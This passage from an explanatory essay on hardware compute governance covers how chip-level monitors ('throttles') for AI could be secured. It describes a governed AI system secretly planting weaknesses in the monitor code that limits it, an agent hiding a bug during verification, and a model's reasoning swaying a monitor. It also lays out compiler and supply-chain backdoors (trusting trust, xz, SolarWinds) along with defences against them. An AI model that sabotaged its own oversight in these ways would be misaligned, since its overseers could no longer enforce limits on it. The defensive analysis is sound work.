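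The larger problem is security. Nobody can patch a flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation, because the signers have given up the power to replace it. A governed system or another attacker could study the baseline for years, and an operator on the system's side would refuse the patch. The baseline therefore needs to be very simple, and its designers should prove its code correct before they make it permanent. Even then, the proof's assumptions about the hardware might turn out to be false after the signers can no longer change the baseline.

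### When an AI system writes the code

Signers need to understand the code they approve, and AI systems now write much of the code that people are asked to approve. According to the news outlet Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. These figures cover the company's code in general, not monitors specifically, but they make it likely that a governed system, or a copy of it, will help write the software that limits it.

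An AI system could weaken a monitor without intending to. An agent trying only to finish its task could hide a bug without noticing it, as one did while verifying the xv6 operating system. A system with a reason to escape its limit might also leave such a weakness on purpose, and reviewers would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

Independent review is the obvious safeguard, but the volume of code makes it difficult. If an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 now contributes 4,500, reading each day's code at 400 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours. A throttle's developers can avoid much of this work by keeping the monitor to a few thousand lines, which several people can read in full, and by changing it rarely.

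AI reviewers can help if they make different mistakes from the author. Two independent reviewers that each miss 20% of the planted flaws will together miss only 4%, but two copies of one model may miss nearly the same 20%. The worst reviewer is another copy of the governed system, because it would share that system's blind spots and possibly its aims. Reviewers should probably also judge the code without seeing the author's explanation, since a model's reasoning can sway a monitor, as happened with one of Anthropic's monitors.

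Human authors pose the same problem. In 2024, a contributor who had helped maintain xz, a compression library found in most Linux systems, for about two years hid a backdoor in it. Reading the public source code wouldn't have revealed the whole backdoor, because part of it was only in the packages that people downloaded. The engineer Andres Freund found it only because he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

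### Trusting the tools

Reviewers read source code, but a processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserts a secret way into the computer whenever the compiler processes the login program. The second inserts both additions whenever the compiler processes a new version of itself. The compiler's author can then delete every trace of the additions from the source code, and each new compiler built with the altered one will still contain them. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who run it through tools they can't trust.

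"Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler that inserts a backdoor into a login program whose source code contains no trace of it. A compiler could alter a throttle's monitor in the same way. Regulators could read every line of the monitor's source code, find nothing wrong and still sign a version that ignores the limit. The risk is greater if the governed system also maintains the compiler or the machines that build the software.

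Attackers have already exploited the gap between source code and finished software. In 2020 they got into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and added a backdoor while the product was being compiled. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

Reproducible builds can expose a compromised build machine. The developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as dates and file order, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Each of flexHEG's signers could build the monitor on its own machines and sign only if its hash matched everyone else's. If an attacker had tampered with the build on one machine, that machine's hash wouldn't match. But if all the signers used the same corrupted compiler, they would all get the same corrupted file.

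David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 thesis, tests the compiler itself. Suppose A is a compiler that people suspect, s is its source code, and T is an unrelated compiler. The test has three steps:

1. Compile s with T. Call the result B₁.
2. Compile s with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ won't match A, because T produces different machine instructions. But if the compilers are sound, B₁ and A both do what s describes, so they should produce identical output from identical input. If A was built by compiling s with itself, B₂ should therefore match A exactly. A hidden addition in A would be missing from B₂, so comparing the two would reveal it.

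Compiler T can have bugs and doesn't have to be fully trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden addition as compiler A. That is more plausible if different people wrote the two compilers decades apart than if the same AI system wrote both last month. A throttle's developers might therefore want to preserve an old compiler for this test. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so people still have to review the source.

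Another safeguard is a public log that anyone can add entries to but nobody can delete entries from unnoticed. Before a device accepts an update, it checks for proof that the log contains the update's hash. These logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which keeps the proof short. With a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, its cloud AI service. An iPhone sends data only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log.

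A log of updates prevents the signers from secretly giving one data centre a weaker monitor than the others, though it doesn't show whether an update is safe. A regulator that needs to keep a classifier secret can publish its hash without the code, so other governments would at least know that a new version existed. The device could also wait a week after an update appears in the log before installing it, which would give outsiders time to object but would also delay urgent repairs.

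### The case against a remote switch

The objection is that a throttle creates a new danger. Someone who steals enough keys could stop the chips that hospitals and companies depend on, and a government could use the same power against a rival.

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposed controls that could disable its chips remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It lists some of the places where people use the chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. The company said such switches would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

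Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up. On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. TRT World reported that the regulator cited American AI experts, who it said had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had a remote shutdown switch. The suspicion alone caused Nvidia trouble, and customers would have much better grounds for it if the switch existed.

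Such suspicions are hard to settle, as a more recent dispute shows. In November 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said curbs on SpaceX's Starshield satellite network were hampering his country's drone defences, but SpaceX denied throttling the network, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Supporters of compute governance have raised related concerns. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose lead authors included the compute governance researcher Lennart Heim, warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power. It recommended leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, using methods that protect privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly as technology changes.

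Petrie and Aarne mainly reply that the guarantee processor's design would be public, whereas Nvidia's strongest criticism was of secret backdoors. Outsiders could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some of the monitor's logic on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. The regular structure of FPGAs may make unexpected changes easier to find. The developers could also vary the configuration without changing what it does, which would make it harder for a dishonest manufacturer to plant a backdoor in advance.

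Openness doesn't prevent misuse by the people who legitimately hold the keys. Shared signing is meant to stop any one of them from imposing excessive restrictions, but it works less well for leases than for updates, because a chip keeps running its existing code if an update gets too few signatures but stops if a lease renewal does. With a five-of-seven rule for both, any three parties could shut down every chip by refusing to renew. Designers could require fewer signatures to renew a lease than to change the code, for instance two instead of five. It would then take six refusals to stop the chips, but only two captured or persuaded signers to keep a dangerous system running.

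Narrow powers limit the harm in either case. A throttle that applies only to very large jobs on data-centre chips wouldn't affect a medical scanner. One-way delivery of leases prevents them from being used for surveillance, and an irrevocable baseline means that a political dispute would slow chips instead of stopping them. Each of these protections also gives a governed system more freedom, since the system could stay below the size threshold or fall back on the baseline. The trade-off seems worth making for small jobs, which can contribute little to a large training run, but it is less attractive for an AI agent that could do serious harm with very little compute.

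### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring a much more limited control. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips help the government locate the chips. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill, dated 15 May 2025. It also says Senator Tom Cotton led the Senate version.

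The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, supporters expected to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill, as reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

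On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called this a significant endorsement, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The measure is not yet law, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 7 December IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package.

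Faisal reports that the act would make the Commerce Department set rules for exported AI chips, under which companies would have to track the chips' location or monitor their inventories. Earlier drafts give more detail, though the final wording may differ. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, would have accepted several methods:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
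- regular certification by a company with US headquarters that it still controls all its chips
- location checks that use signals between the chip and a trusted server

An amendment from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have given the department a year to require location verification before anyone exported a chip or transferred it within a foreign country. The verification would have had to use technology that was already feasible when the act became law.

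The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that such technology existed. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

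Nvidia's actions have since weakened the industry's case. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the location and identity of chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This shows that tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but a smuggler could leave the software off, and Nvidia had earlier declined to say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Inspections and inventories need no new technology, so the dispute is mostly about the signal-based method.

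The act deals with where a chip is located. A chip in an approved data centre would pass a location check even while running a forbidden training job, so the act would provide no meter or monitor for a compliance throttle. It could still lead to some of the groundwork, such as reliable chip identities and regular reporting to a regulator.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. Somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would add something like an actuator. But if the licence depended only on who owned the chip and where it was, a governed system in an approved data centre could break every other rule and still get its next licence.
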